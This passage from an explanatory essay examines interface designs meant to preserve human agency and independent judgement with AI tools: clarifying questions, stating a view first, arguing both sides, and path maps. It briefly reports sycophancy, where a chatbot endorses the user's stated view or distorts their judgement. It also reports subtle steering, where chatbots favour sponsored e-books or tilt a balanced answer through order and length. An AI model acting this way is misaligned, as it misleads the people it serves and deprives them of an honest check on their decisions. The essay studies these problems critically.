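Someone who types a short prompt into an image generator lets the software decide things such as the place, time of day and style. The finished image then becomes an anchor, and the person corrects it instead of questioning those choices.

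Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, built a tool at Google DeepMind that moves these choices to the front. It makes images, stories and videos, and works in several steps:

1. The user types a prompt and sets how freely the AI may add to it. For a picture of a cat's party, the middle setting might add a table and the highest a disco ball.
2. The tool draws a diagram of what it plans to include, with solid borders around things the user mentioned and dashed borders around things it has inferred. The user can edit either.
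3. It asks questions with three to five possible answers each, plus a "You Decide" button that hands the choice to the AI.
4. The user can adjust features of the whole work, such as lighting or narrative tone, and check the revised prompt before the AI generates anything.

Eight Google DeepMind employees, who had all recently used generative AI for creative work, tried the tool for half an hour. They rated its effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), where 3 meant no change. Their sense of agency averaged 4.09 and control 3.89, but ownership averaged only 3.22 and authorship 2.75. All eight thought the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did.

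One designer said the questions "highlighted my assumptions". Another participant felt no ownership of the final work because the tool had offered options at every step, and by the end was unsure whether the result was what they had originally wanted. People who chose between an AI's rewrites in Maier's experiment similarly felt little ownership.

Eight people are too few to support a general claim, and they rated their own employer's tool without a comparison group. They also rated how the process felt. To test whether they had more control, the researchers would have to vary the AI's starting assumptions at random and count how often they remained in the finished work.

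Such a test could expose a weakness in the method. An AI that asks "city street, alley or rooftop?" shows that the setting is undecided, but all three options are urban. The art director can still type in a pale, empty landscape, but someone who hadn't already thought of one may not. Asking an open question before showing any options would leave more room for other ideas, but it would require more typing.

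### Stating a view first

The analyst trial prompted two simple proposals for using agents. One is to have the agent ask for the person's view before giving its own. The other is to have it argue both sides.

The trial provides only weak evidence that having people state a preference before the agent does would help. The agent's lean had a smaller effect on analysts who had already stated a preference, but the researchers did not assign anyone to go first.

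Sycophancy complicates this remedy. The agent in the trial was assigned its side by coin flip, so it often disagreed with analysts who had stated a view. An ordinary chatbot that is told the user's preference first may endorse it. The person then keeps the decision but gets no useful check on it. People can avoid this by writing down their preference without showing it to the AI, then comparing it with the AI's answer.

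Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a version of that in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), well before people routinely took advice from chatbots. Participants decided how to change meals to reduce their carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared ordinary advice and explanations with three designs meant to make people think first:

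- People made their own decision, then saw the AI's and could change their mind.
- People saw the AI's advice only after a delay.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked to ask for it.

Together, these designs reduced but did not eliminate overreliance, compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation. They most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and those people may need the help least.

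The experiment is the best support for the view-first method, but its questions had right answers. A pause lets someone notice that a suggested ingredient is high in starch, but there is no such mistake to catch when choosing a cover. Among the students who argued with GPT-4.5, answering first also did little to help those who were unsure of their answers.

Recording a view also leaves evidence of what changed, even if the person later gives it up. The analysts couldn't tell afterwards how much the agent had influenced them, but a designer who wrote "pale landscape" on Monday and approved a dark street on Thursday can at least ask why.

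### Hearing both sides

Turner suggests giving an agent standing written instructions to state its choices explicitly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner would also want to know how the conclusions change under the alternatives. Turner is an experienced user but did not test this advice, and no group in the analyst trial had an agent that argued both sides.

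The proposal addresses a gap, because the agent in the trial rarely explained why someone might prefer the other option. But a second argument may not be enough. An AI can give both options a paragraph and still favour one through the order, the length or the choice of examples. The chatbots that promoted e-books also described the other titles, but more briefly and flatly. Written reasons also made MIT Solve's screeners more likely to go along with some of the AI's rejections, so adding reasons doesn't automatically make people more independent.

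A stricter version would forbid the AI from making recommendations and have it answer the same questions about each option. This resembles the request for a table, which defeated sponsored recommendations in tests on language models. This approach should work best when the person knows which questions matter. Someone who doesn't know how to choose between two statistical methods may ask the agent to pick one.

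*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) goes beyond two options by showing users the branching choices that a data-analysis agent made, the details of each path, and how much each decision affects the result. Its designers expect larger maps to require more mental effort, so their user study varies how much content people see. Such a map could have shown the farming cooperative's board how much the estimate depended on the analyst's definition of productivity.

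An experiment could test both remedies by reusing the randomised lean. One group of analysts would work with the original agent, a second with an agent that asks for their view first, and a third with an agent that argues both sides. If a remedy works, the lean should have a smaller effect on that group than on the first.

The test would need more people than the original trial. The 95% confidence interval for the 72-point effect ran from 60 to 83, which implies a standard error of about 6 points. The difference between two groups of that size would have a standard error of about 8 points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference, so it would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 23 points. A trial with fifty analysts per group could therefore detect a remedy that cut the effect from 72 points to 49, but would probably miss one that cut it to 60.

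### The price of keeping the decision

In the 2021 experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Similarly, in the research on sycophancy, people gave higher ratings to the AI that distorted their judgement. A company that chose between designs by customer satisfaction would pick the wrong one in both cases.

Some of these methods can be pleasant, though. People with Maier's questioning AI tended to enjoy the task more than the other groups, although they also found it mentally demanding. People tolerate this kind of question better than a delay, perhaps because they get something from the question, such as a new fact about infrared cameras, and nothing from waiting.

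Writing down a view can add little time if people do it only for selected decisions. The analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes. If they spent two minutes writing down a view for each of the four analytical decisions, that would add eight minutes, or about 12%. Doing the same for every line of code would take away most of the agent's advantage.

Rewriting produced the highest-rated ideas in Maier's first experiment. A company that needs one polished product description may reasonably accept less variety and a writer who feels less attached to the text in return for higher quality, but a team that needs many different concepts may not.

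For the crime novel, the extra time is probably best spent before the brief is written. Ten minutes of sketching without the AI could add a pale landscape to the options, just as a person's plan kept stories more varied in the writing chains.
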